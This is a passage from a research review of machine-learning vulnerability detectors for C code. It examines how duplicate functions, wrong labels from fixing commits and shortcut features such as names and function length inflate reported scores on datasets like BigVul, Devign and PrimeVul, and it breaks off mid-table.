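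The counts support this explanation. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) gives 10,900 vulnerable and 177,736 non-vulnerable functions for BigVul. Li and colleagues found 177,842 self-identical pairs, only 106 more than the number of non-vulnerable functions. The extra 106 pairs may be fixes that changed only spacing, which their comparison ignored.

An unchanged function is an ordinary safe example, and it leaks nothing unless another entry contains the same code. Li and colleagues' cleaning reduced the seven datasets from 304,726 pairs to 100,745, a fall of 67%, but most of the pairs it removed were BigVul's self-identical pairs. Excluding those, the cleaning removed 26,139 of 126,884 pairs, or 21%.

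### How much copies can add to a score

Let *d* be the share of test functions with a copy in training and *c* the detector's accuracy on those functions. As before, *s* is its self-testing accuracy and *n* its accuracy on new code from the same source, so

*s* = *dc* + (1 − *d*)*n*

and leakage adds *s* − *n* = *d*(*c* − *n*). Suppose 18.9% of test functions have copies, and the detector labels 98% of those and 60% of new functions correctly. Its score is 0.189 × 0.98 + 0.811 × 0.60 = 0.67, so the copies add 0.07. The formula also works for recall if *d* counts only vulnerable functions, but not for F1, which isn't an average over test functions.

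An accuracy of 98% on copies is realistic. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) studies a related task, sorting malicious programs into families using images made from their files. On every dataset, the models correctly classified between 94.1% and 100% of the test images that had a near-duplicate in the training data.

One of the best-known falls is from 0.776 on BigVul's own test data to 0.519 on a separate benchmark, which Li and colleagues measured with UniXcoder. For copies alone to explain it, accuracy on new BigVul code would also have to be 0.519. Even if the detector labelled every copy correctly, the required share would be

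*d* = (0.776 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.53

So 53% of the test functions would need a copy in training, about four times the 12.7% that Ding and colleagues found among BigVul's vulnerable test functions. VulSpot's 57% is higher, but it comes from a different dataset, and most of the matches are repaired versions with the opposite label, which would not help a detector answer from memory.

### Removing the copies

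Croft and colleagues tested LineVul on the full test set and again after removing the functions that had a near-copy with the same label in the training set. They ran each experiment on five random splits and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the labels.

| Dataset | MCC with copies | MCC without | Recall with copies | Recall without |
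|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.765 | 0.762 |
| Devign | 0.284 | 0.244 | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Juliet | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.799 |
| D2A | 0.774 | 0.141 | 0.630 | 0.049 |

On D2A, nearly all of the detector's apparent skill came from copies, and without them it found only 5% of the vulnerable functions. On BigVul, 17% of the functions have a copy, but removing the copies changed almost nothing. Most BigVul functions are safe, and the detector probably labels new safe functions correctly almost as often as copied ones. In that case *c* − *n* is close to zero, so even a large *d* adds little.

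Copies with contradictory labels lower the score. When Croft and colleagues removed Juliet functions whose exact code also appeared with the other label, LineVul's MCC rose from 0.910 to 0.999. Removing copies with matching labels as well as those with contradictory labels could leave the score almost unchanged, because two large effects would offset each other.

Copies also inflate scores in automatic repair, where a model writes the corrected code. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) studied VulRepair, a repair model whose dataset merges BigVul and CVEfixes. After they removed repeats within each part, 796 of the 1,615 test samples (49%) were also in the training set. They trained each model six times with different random seeds and counted a repair as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded repair.

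| Model | Original data | Copies removed from test set | Copies removed from training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 40.4% | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| CodeBERT | 33.2% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.5% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| UniXcoder | 41.0% | 9.1% | 4.8% |

The last column also reflects a smaller training set (4,387 samples instead of 5,183), so the middle column is the better estimate of how much the copies contributed. By the formula above, VulRepair must have repaired about 68% of the copied samples correctly, compared with 13% of the new ones. When Yadav and Wilson also removed samples that were identical except for the recorded type of flaw, VulRepair's score fell from 13.2% to 10.3%.

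These drops in repair scores do not carry over directly to detection, because copied items can inflate a detection score by less. A model that cannot repair new code scores close to zero on it, so remembering the answer to a copied item can add almost that item's full value. A detector that guesses on a balanced test set is already right half the time, so remembering the answer can add at most half the item's value on average.

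### Measuring memorisation directly

Code models can memorise their training data. *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers added wrong labels to the training data. Code2Vec, a model with more capacity than its task required, fitted these labels almost as well as the originals, which it could do only by memorising individual examples. Another model, Code2Seq, could not fit them perfectly. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) reports that the more often a snippet occurred in the training data, the more often code-generating models reproduced it.

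In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight code language models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, for memorisation, since their pretraining data may include the datasets' public code. They gave each model a function, then versions of it with more and more variables given random names. Renaming a variable does not add or remove a flaw, so a model that detects flaws from what the code does should give the same answer each time. The sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance from one level of renaming to the next.

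Sensitivity was between 0.4 and 0.8 on Devign, ReVeal, DiverseVul and two other vulnerability datasets, but below 0.1 on CVEfixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learnt general patterns from CVEfixes instead of memorising it. Their less favourable explanation is that a model that has seen many copies of a function may still recognise it after small changes. This is at least as plausible, since CVEfixes has by far the highest rate of repeated pairs in Li and colleagues' count. A model that gives the same answer for every function would also have a sensitivity of zero. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model may rely on informative variable names in code it has never seen.

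### The share of the gap that copies explain

Copies could account for the whole gap in a dataset like Li and colleagues' uncleaned CVEfixes. If 43% of the test items have a copy in training and half the items are vulnerable, a detector that labels every copy correctly from memory and the rest at random would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.715.

Exact copies explain much less of the gap in BigVul. If 12.7% of the test functions have copies in the training set and UniXcoder labels all of them correctly, its accuracy on new BigVul code is (0.776 − 0.127) / 0.873 = 0.743. Leakage from exact copies then adds 0.033, about an eighth of the 0.257 gap. The true contribution is probably smaller, because Li and colleagues seem to have trained on the cleaned pairs, from which they had already removed exact copies. They describe their datasets as balanced, and BigVul is balanced only without its unchanged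 functions. Other causes account for at least 0.224 of the gap.

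## How labels are made and why they leave misleading clues

One likely cause of the rest of BigVul's gap is how researchers label the data. They usually infer labels from a commit that fixes a vulnerability, without inspecting each function. They mark every function the commit changed as vulnerable and treat the functions it left unchanged as safe. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, point out that such a label shows only that somebody asserted the function was vulnerable. It doesn't show which statement is at fault, whether an attacker can reach it, or whether the label is right.

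Each step also creates differences between the two classes that are unrelated to the flaws. A shortcut feature, or spurious correlation, is a property that predicts the label in one dataset without being the flaw itself.

### Finding the fixing commit

A dataset can include only flaws that somebody reported and linked to a fix, so a project's reporting habits affect how much of the dataset's vulnerable code comes from it. The Linux kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and now assigns thousands a year. Linux therefore supplies 75% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in VulSpot, according to Ouchebara and Dupont.

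If the share of vulnerable samples differs between projects, a model can score better by recognising the project. In Devign, the share is 68% for Linux and 32% for Wireshark. At those rates, a detector that flagged everything from Linux and nothing from Wireshark would be 68% accurate on a test set with equal numbers from each, without looking for flaws.

The search also picks up commits that don't fix a vulnerability. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions, but Croft and colleagues found that most of Chromium's vulnerability reports led to the wrong commits, because the project's main repository is not on GitHub. *Mono* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the patches in MegaVul, another dataset built from CVE records, and found that over 30% were not security fixes.

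### Marking every changed function vulnerable

The fix for CVE-2019-11922 in the compression library zstd changes four functions. In one it adds a missing check on the size of the output buffer, and in the other three it only adds debug messages. BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. When the AI agent in *VulValidate* rebuilt the old version and attacked it, the function that lacked the check wrote past the end of the buffer, while the other three ran without a fault.

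Gao and colleagues describe a commit that produced 15 labels in MegaVul, 14 of them wrong. Most of its changes replaced ordinary assertions (checks that stop a program when a condition fails) with the project's own version. The ordinary assertions therefore appear in 14 functions wrongly labelled vulnerable, and a model can learn to treat them as a sign of vulnerability.

Long functions are also more likely to be labelled vulnerable, partly because they have more lines for a commit to touch. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted PrimeVul's training functions by length into five roughly equal groups. The share labelled vulnerable rose from 0.27% in the shortest group to 9.38% in the longest. Since the overall share is 3.0%, the longest fifth contains about 60% of the vulnerable functions. Ranking functions by length alone separated vulnerable functions from the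 rest about as well as a trained CodeBERT.

PrimeVul's labels are unusually accurate, so label errors are unlikely to be the main reason for this pattern. Long functions probably contain more flaws, so length is a reasonable guide to where to look, but not to what is wrong. Length can also mislead, because repairs usually add code. The patched version is longer in 81% of the training pairs that Bian and colleagues examined, and in 87.5% of those in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026).

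### Treating unchanged functions as safe

Datasets differ in where their safe functions come from. BigVul's are the other functions in the files that a fix changed, while Devign's come from commits judged unrelated to security. In VulSpot, 93% of the safe C and C++ functions are ones the fix did not change. Ouchebara and Dupont note that these are easier to classify than repaired functions. A repaired function differs from its vulnerable version by a median of two statements, whereas an unchanged function may have nothing in common with the vulnerable one.

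Models may learn what kinds of function tend to need security fixes. *Smart Cuts* (2025) reports that the vulnerable functions hardest for models to learn were shorter and less complex than average, and needed smaller repairs. It suggests that these functions lack structural patterns that the models rely on.

Some of the untouched functions also contain unreported flaws. Croft and colleagues cite earlier work in which they found at least twice as many of these hidden vulnerabilities as known ones. If a detector correctly flags such a function, the result counts as a false alarm.

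### Checking 300 labels by hand

Risse and colleagues measured how often functions labelled vulnerable really are. They randomly sampled 100 such functions from each of Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul, covering 80 projects and fixes from 2010 to 2022. Two security researchers independently read each function's fixing commit and its CVE report, if there was one. They had 15 minutes per function to decide whether it was the source of a vulnerability, and the work took more than 150 hours.

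The two researchers agreed on 82% of the functions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64. They settled the remaining cases by discussion, except for three Devign functions that neither could decide.

| Dataset | Truly vulnerable | Wrong commit | Changed to accommodate the fix | Unrelated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 47 | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| BigVul | 39 | 13 | 29 | 19 |
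| DiverseVul | 65 | 1 | 23 | 11 |

The last three columns give the reasons for the wrong labels. In Devign, the main problem was commits that fixed no vulnerability. Risse and colleagues blame the keyword search, but Zhou and colleagues also had researchers check the commits, and they must have missed these errors. In the other two datasets, the most common error was labelling a function as vulnerable when it had changed only to accommodate the repair. For example, fixing a buffer overflow may require a new parameter for the buffer's size, and every function that calls the repaired one must then change to supply it. Unrelated changes include edits to spacing and comments.

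### Why audits disagree

Other audits also found many errors, but their rates differ. The table shows the share of vulnerable labels that each judged correct.

| Dataset | Risse and colleagues | Croft and colleagues | Audits cited by Ouchebara and Dupont | *VulValidate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 47% | 80% | – | – |
| BigVul | 39% | 54% | 25% | 40% |
| CVEfixes | – | – | 52% | – |
| DiverseVul | 65% | – | 60% | 56% |
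| PrimeVul | – | – | 86–92% | 92% |

Croft and colleagues checked 70 functions from each dataset. They found that 29% of the labels in D2A were correct, compared with all of those in Juliet, where programmers wrote each flaw deliberately.

Risse and colleagues offer two reasons why their figures are lower than those of Croft and colleagues. The better-supported reason is that Croft and colleagues used a looser standard. They accepted a label if the change was relevant to the reported flaw, and they counted ambiguous cases, such as callers of a flawed function, as correct. Risse and colleagues counted only the flawed function itself. They also say, mistakenly, that the earlier team checked all functions, including safe ones, whose labels are more often right, but Croft and colleagues state that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable.

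Sampling cannot explain the difference on BigVul, because all 70 functions in the earlier audit are also among the later study's 100. According to *VulValidate*, the two teams agreed on 77% of those 70. The published rates imply that the later team rejected 14 labels the earlier team had accepted, and accepted only two the earlier team had rejected.

The treatment of callers explains less of the difference on Devign. Croft and colleagues judged that about 7% of the labels they checked came from commits that fixed no vulnerability, compared with 27% in the later study. This gap accounts for 20 of the 33 points between the two accuracy figures. Commit messages are often vague, and the teams may have disagreed about whether a commit fixed a vulnerability or an ordinary bug.

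The agent in *VulValidate* tested every function labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul by trying to trigger a flaw. It rejected 43% of BigVul's labels, 11% of DiverseVul's and 1% of PrimeVul's. Most of the labels it neither confirmed nor rejected remain undecided. Two researchers reviewed 581 cases without seeing the agent's decisions, and they agreed with at least 90% of those decisions in every group.

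The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 BigVul functions. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, it triggered a real defect in a function that they had rejected. They had judged either that the reported flaw was in another function or that the commit was not a security fix. A function can therefore be vulnerable, as labeled, even though the commit that supplied the label fixed something else.

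Researchers can reduce these errors, but PrimeVul's rules for doing so also discard many true vulnerabilities. CleanVul instead has a language model rate each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it is to fix a vulnerability, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025). Some errors remain even under strict rules. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) applied rules like PrimeVul's to recent vulnerabilities, read 60 of the resulting functions, and discarded ten because the flaw was outside the function.

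### When the test set repeats the errors

The label errors in these datasets follow patterns that a model can learn, and the same procedure labels both the training and test data, so learning the errors can raise the test score. Random errors would usually lower it, because a model cannot predict them. Chakraborty and colleagues noted in 2020 that biases from collecting and labelling a dataset affect the training and test data equally. Suppose a fix changes 20 functions that call `copy_name`, all 20 are labelled vulnerable, and a random split puts 16 in the training data and four in the test data. A model that learns to flag any function containing `copy_name` will match the labels of all four test functions, even if none of them is flawed.

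A detector that found only real flaws would score worse. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable labels that are right, and assume that every function labelled safe really is safe. A detector that flags exactly the flawed functions has a precision of 1 and a recall of *a*, measured against the recorded labels, so

F1 = 2*a* / (1 + *a*)

The table compares this value with the best published scores that Risse and colleagues list.

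| Dataset | Labels that are right | F1 for flagging exactly the real flaws | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 47% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| BigVul | 39% | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| DiverseVul | 65% | 0.79 | 0.48 |

On BigVul, a perfect detector would score 0.56, or 0.70 using the lower error rate from Croft and colleagues. To reach 0.96, a model must also flag most of the functions wrongly labelled vulnerable, without flagging those labelled safe. The wrongly labelled functions were all changed by a commit in the dataset.

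Detectors can reproduce the errors in their labels. Croft and colleagues ran LineVul on functions they had checked by hand. All of these functions were originally labelled vulnerable, so LineVul's precision under the original labels was 1 regardless of which ones it flagged. Under the corrected labels, its precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A. A detector that flagged mislabelled and truly vulnerable functions at the same rate would have lost 20%, 46% and 71%. LineVul lost slightly more, so it flagged mislabelled functions at a rate at least as high as truly vulnerable ones.

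*VulValidate* reports a larger test that also includes safe functions. LineVul, trained on BigVul's original labels, had a precision of 0.907 on the original test set and 0.467 on the corrected one, while its recall stayed at about 0.81. Part of the drop in precision comes from removing undecided functions and duplicates. But the published figures imply that for every 100 truly vulnerable functions LineVul found, it also flagged about 82 that the audit had relabeled as safe. The F1 scores of all five detectors tested fell on both BigVul and DiverseVul.

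### Functions that need outside context

Even a correct label may depend on context outside the function, as it did for all 151 functions that Risse and colleagues confirmed as vulnerable. The same two researchers judged this independently and agreed in 98% of cases.

In the TensorFlow Lite example, CVE-2021-29599, the crash happens only if a caller passes zero. The "vulnerable" label therefore depends on both the function and the code that calls it, but the detector receives only the function.

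In each dataset, between 40% and 47% of the vulnerable functions depended on an argument in this way. Another 43% to 52% depended on what some other function does, and the rest depended on type definitions, global settings or the system running the program.

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe, 30 from each dataset, and tried to invent a reasonable context that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. One of these, `HTTP_Clone` from the web cache Varnish, crashes if a caller gives it a null pointer (an address that points to nothing).

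This second test is easy to fail because most C functions that accept a pointer will crash if they receive an invalid one, and programmers often rely on callers to pass valid ones. The result shows that a reader can rarely be certain a function is safe, but not that safe and vulnerable functions look alike.

### The argument from missing context

Risse and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations are "the only plausible explanation" for the detectors' good performance. They argue that if a function's code is not enough to determine its label, a model that predicts the label from that code must be using something other than the flaw. They support this with a classifier that uses only word counts, but acknowledge that they have not proved that leading detectors work this way.

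The argument has a gap, because inconclusive evidence can still make one answer more likely. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable. An unchecked risky operation, such as dividing by an argument that might be zero, appears in 20 of the vulnerable functions and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Nobody can tell from the code alone which of these 115 functions are vulnerable. Flagging all 115 still gives a precision of 0.17, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.24, while flagging all 1,000 functions gives an F1 of 0.095. The detector would do better than chance using evidence that a human reviewer would also use.

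The strength of the evidence for shortcut features therefore depends on the dataset. Unchecked operations could plausibly contribute to a score of 0.48 on DiverseVul. The best score on Devign, 0.68, needs little explanation because flagging every function gives about 0.63. On BigVul, missing context and label errors together make a score of 0.96 very hard to explain without shortcut features.

The study shows that a yes-or-no label for a single function is a poor test of whether a detector can identify vulnerabilities. By the researchers' standard, none of the 151 functions could be judged on its own, so the share of functions in these datasets that can be is probably below about 2%. That share could differ in other languages, since the sample is mostly C code. The study doesn't show how much of any particular detector's score comes from fair evidence.

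A later study with a different standard reached a lower figure. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions and a summary of each confirmed flaw. The model judged that 99 of the functions (72%) required outside evidence, leaving 28% that a reader could decide from the code alone. The summaries may have made the flaws seem more obvious from the code than they would be to someone searching for them.

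Supplying more code helps only partly. Gao and colleagues report that the context their system collected improved existing detectors' accuracy by 15%. But they estimate that 16.7% of the CVEs in MegaVul have patches whose purpose remains unclear even with the rest of the project available. One of these patches stopped a program from giving service accounts placeholder email addresses, a practice that broke a rule not stated in the code. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) likewise finds that adding surrounding code alone does not solve the problem.

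Liu and Böhme ran the most direct test of the argument. Böhme also worked on the original study. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 single functions from 50 vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026, and asked it to identify what the developer had assumed and when those assumptions would fail. The model could report several possible flaws per function, and for 39 of the 50 functions at least one report correctly explained the known vulnerability. In 33 cases it reported that flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one, so it was responding to the code the repair changed.

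Liu and Böhme checked the first report for each function and found that 37 described real flaws and 13 were false alarms. In ten of the 13, the model had correctly described how the function could fail, but a caller or a called function prevented the failure. Missing context therefore caused most of the false alarms, but the functions' own code still held useful evidence about their flaws. This doesn't show whether small trained classifiers use that evidence, since they output only a probability and give no explanation to check.

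## Experiments showing that detectors use features unrelated to the flaw

Researchers need experiments to find out what a detector responds to. They can hide most of the code from a model and measure how well it still scores, which mainly tests the dataset. They can also change the code without altering the flaw and check whether the prediction changes, which tests the detector.

### Predicting labels from word counts

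Risse and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, using only the number of times each word occurs in a function. For `slice_size`, the input would show that `num_splits` occurs three times and `return` twice, but not that the code divides by `num_splits` without checking that it is nonzero. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column of the table gives the F1 score from flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from the proportion of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

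| Dataset | Word counts | Best published F1 | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, a classifier that uses only word counts gets a score that would normally suggest an excellent detector. On Devign, its F1 is no better than that of flagging everything, so accuracy is more informative. Its accuracy is 63%, compared with 68% for the best published model and 54% for flagging nothing, so word counts alone achieve about two-thirds of the best model's improvement over flagging nothing. SNOPY, the model with the highest F1 on Devign, ignores code unrelated to the fix during training to avoid shortcut features, but its F1 is only 0.06 higher than the word-count classifier's.

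The result on DiverseVul is close to chance. Risse and colleagues suggest that this dataset may contain fewer features that a model can exploit, but they do not consider this proved. A model could also exploit features that word counts miss, such as the order of statements.

The experiment shows that a model can score well on BigVul without using the structure of the code. It doesn't show that published detectors get their scores this way, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways. Word counts also include some information relevant to the flaw, such as how often a function copies memory.

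### Code metrics and language models

A later study, *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025), used cleaner data and also tested the detectors themselves. It described each PrimeVul function by 23 measurements of its syntax, such as the number of loops, parameters, `goto` statements and pointer dereferences. A classifier trained on these measurements had an F1 of 0.203, compared with 0.207 for UniXcoder, the best of the five code language models tested, and 0.044 for random guessing. A classifier trained on only one measurement still reached more than 90% of the language models' performance.

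Weissberg and colleagues then changed the value of a metric and found that the language models' predictions tended to shift in proportion. Giving the models the metrics as extra input did not improve their scores, which suggests that the two approaches use some of the same information. Unlike the word-count experiment, these results provide evidence about the models themselves.

Some of these metrics are reasonable signs of risk, however, because many C vulnerabilities occur in pointer operations and memory allocations. The results are consistent with a model that estimates how risky a function looks without identifying a particular flaw. They also agree with Bian and colleagues' finding that function length alone ranks PrimeVul functions about as well as a trained CodeBERT does.

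### Tracing a prediction back to the code

Attribution methods score each token (a word or symbol) by how much it contributed to a prediction. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) applied one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to the detector VulDeePecker. The method divides the network's output among the units in the layer before, according to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. The data contained 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled as having a buffer-related flaw.

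Arp and colleagues listed the ten tokens in each snippet that were most relevant to VulDeePecker's prediction. The placeholder INT1 was on the list for 71% of snippets, an opening bracket for 61% and an asterisk for 47%. They conclude that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artefacts. But brackets are so common in C that they would often appear on such a list by chance, and placeholders like INT1 frequently stand for buffer sizes, which do matter for an overflow.

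They also found buffer sizes that occur almost entirely in one class. For example, 115 of the 116 arrays of size 32 are in snippets labelled safe. This imbalance can't explain VulDeePecker's score, because its preparation step replaces numbers with placeholders before the network receives them. The same step also removes information needed to judge whether a snippet is vulnerable, since nobody can tell whether data fits in a buffer of unknown size.

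Their comparison with a simpler model is more persuasive. A linear classifier trained on sequences of three tokens caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets at a false alarm rate of 2.9%. VulDeePecker, with 18 times as many parameters, caught 81.8% at the same false alarm rate. A detector can therefore score well on this dataset without following a value all the way through a snippet.

The attribution method itself may also be wrong. Cheng (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, tested ten explanation methods on vulnerability detectors and found all of them poor at picking out the vulnerable lines. Cheng blames both the methods, which select important features badly, and the detectors, which learn irrelevant artefacts. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) proposes a metric called Detection Alignment to expose reliance on spurious correlations.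 The metric can use several attribution methods but inherits any errors they make.

*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) deletes parts of a flagged function for as long as the model keeps flagging what remains, then checks whether the flaw is still there. This method doesn't use relevance scores. If it reduced `slice_size` to a fragment without the division and the model still flagged it, the division would not be necessary for the prediction. However, such fragments look unlike the complete functions in the training data, so the model may treat them differently.

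### Edits that preserve meaning

Another approach keeps the function whole and changes something unrelated to the flaw, as Djiré and colleagues did when they renamed variables. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six language models for code, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on a wider range of such edits.

They wrote ten edits, plus an eleventh that applies a randomly chosen one of the ten to each function. Their Algorithm 1 measures the effect of each edit in three steps:

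1. Train the model on the original code and compare its scores on the original and edited test sets.
2. Apply the same edit to the training code, retrain, and test on the edited test set again.
3. Test the retrained model on test sets with each of the other edits.

The table shows the average change from the score on unedited data.

| Training code | Test code | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker data, F1 |
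|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Edited | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Edited | Same edit | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Edited | Different edit | −0.032 | −0.059 |

The edits lowered the models' average accuracy on Devign by 0.025, which is about a fifth of their advantage over flagging nothing (0.657 compared with 0.544). The loss is about a tenth of UniXcoder's 0.257 fall from BigVul's own test data to a separate benchmark, although that figure comes from different data. The change in accuracy also understates how many predictions changed. For example, if an edit makes 8% of the answers wrong and corrects another 5.5%, it changes 13.5% of the predictions but lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points.

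The edits behind the average also differed widely in effect. Adding spaces lowered scores by less than one point, and renaming the function or its parameters lowered them by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters reduced scores by between 2.3 and 10.6 points depending on the model, and pasting in training code as a comment reduced them by between 2.1 and 11.5. Defining an extra function and calling it lowered scores by up to 18.1 points.

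Risse and Böhme note that when an edit lowers a model's performance, it may have removed a feature the model relied on or added one that misled it. The distinction matters when explaining why detectors score well on their own dataset. Pasting in a comment leaves all the original code in place, so a drop in performance shows that the model is easy to distract, but not that its earlier correct answers depended on comments.

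### Random and targeted names

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, show how much a detector's score depends on which names an edit introduces. They first replaced variable names at random. They then replaced the variable names in each vulnerable test function with names that were common in safe training functions but absent from vulnerable ones, and did the reverse for safe functions. In a second test, they inserted calls to library functions typical of the opposite class, inside a block that never runs. The table shows the F1 scores of two of their three models.

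| Change to test code | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, BigVul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Random names | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Targeted names | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Random unused code | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Targeted unused calls | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Targeted names and calls | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

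In one example, CodeBERT gave a function with a memory leak a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. After Rahman and colleagues renamed its variables `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 0.23, although the leak was still there.

The targeted edits show that the models respond to names and calls unrelated to the flaw, but they don't measure how much of the original score came from those features. Rahman and colleagues used the correct label of every test function to choose the misleading names, so the result is a worst case that ordinary code from another project would not reproduce. Random renaming better indicates how much the models depended on the original names. It did not lower the score on Devign and lowered it by at most 0.04 on BigVul. The models may still have relied on other clues, such as the library calls.

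These models may also differ from the ones with the highest BigVul scores. CodeBERT's F1 on BigVul is 0.36 here, but Ding and colleagues measured 0.629, and word counts alone gave 0.86. Such large differences suggest the teams prepared the data differently, so a shortcut in one version of BigVul may be missing from another.

### Larger language models after fine-tuning

Models with billions of parameters have similar weaknesses after fine-tuning (further training) on these datasets. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun et al., 2026) fine-tuned five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on functions from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes. Seven edits, including renaming, added comments and unreachable code, lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points.

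They also trained versions that write out their reasoning before answering, using explanations that a stronger model had written after being given the correct label. The same edits lowered the F1 of these versions by at most about one point. Huang and colleagues see this as greater robustness, but the reasoning versions were also worse detectors. When the safe examples were unrelated functions, their accuracy was 62% to 68%, compared with 75% to 82% without reasoning. The published rates imply that flagging every function would give about 57%, so the reasoning versions were closer to chance and edits had less room to lower their accuracy. Huang and colleagues raise the same concern about another of their tests, in which the reasoning models seemed unaffected by how much a repair had changed the code.

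Huang and colleagues found stronger evidence by keeping the vulnerable test functions and replacing the unrelated safe functions with patched ones. For models trained on unrelated safe functions without reasoning, the false alarm rate rose from 22–30% to about 94–95%. These models had apparently learned which kinds of function tend to need a security fix, and they kept flagging those functions after the fix.

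### Training against known shortcuts

If researchers know that a model relies on variable names, they can add code with altered names to the training set and retrain the model, which is a form of data augmentation. In Risse and Böhme's experiment, applying the same edit to the training data as to the test data restored an average of 69% of the accuracy lost on Devign. Earlier studies had reported similar benefits, but they also used the same or closely related edits in training and testing, such as two ways of renaming variables.

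When the training and test edits differed, the benefit disappeared. On Devign, all six models did worse than if they had trained on the original code, and the average loss was 30% larger. On the VulDeePecker data, four of the six did worse. Training on a random mixture of the other edits recovered part of the loss, perhaps because some edits resemble each other. The models had mostly learned to handle particular edits rather than to ignore irrelevant features in general.

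Some detectors filter the code before the model receives it. *LLMxCPG* (2025) gives a language model only a slice of the program, selected using a graph of how statements and values depend on one another. The paper argues that this makes the detector resistant to surface changes. Such filtering can remove comments and unused code, but any misleading clue within the slice still reaches the model.

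*VISION* (2025) instead uses a language model to generate counterfactuals, which are minimally changed copies of functions, and trains the detector on them to help it separate real flaws from spurious features. Pairwise accuracy rose from 4.5% to 95.8%, and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 0.7% to over 85%. If the same procedure generated the test pairs, the detector may have learned that procedure's typical edits, much as Risse and Böhme's models learned particular edits.

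Rahman and colleagues took a statistical approach in a system called CausalVul. They assume that a hidden factor, such as who wrote the code, affects both a function's names and its chance of being flawed. An inexperienced developer might like the name `myvar` and also make more mistakes, so `myvar` would predict flaws without causing any. A standard adjustment removes this link by averaging over the possible names:

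P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *M* = *m*) P(*M* = *m*)

Here *X* is the code, *Y* is the label and *M* is the set of names and library calls. The sum runs over the possible values *m*, and do(*X* = *x*) means setting the code to *x* regardless of who would normally write it. Suppose 20% of functions use `myvar`, and the model gives a piece of code a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable with that name and 0.4 without it. The adjusted probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, whichever name the function uses.

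CausalVul trains a small network on two summaries. The first describes the function itself and comes from the last layer of a model such as CodeBERT. The second comes from the model's first four layers and describes a different function with the same label and similar names or calls. To classify a new function, CausalVul pairs it with 40 random training functions and averages the predictions. The function's own summary still contains information about its names, so the method works only if the network has learned to take that information from the other summary.

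CausalVul raised F1 by up to 0.05 on Devign's own test set and up to 0.03 on BigVul's. It helped more against some of the edits it was designed for. When the Devign test code was edited to include targeted library calls, the best variant raised UniXcoder's F1 from 0.35 to 0.57. But two of the three variants made GraphCodeBERT worse on the same test, and after both targeted edits no model's F1 exceeded 0.10 on BigVul. Risse and Böhme point out that the study tested only edits the method had prepared for.

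Rahman and colleagues did test CausalVul across datasets. The table shows the highest F1 that any variant achieved, and the last column is again calculated from prevalence.

| Trained on → tested on | Model | Ordinary training | CausalVul | Flag everything |
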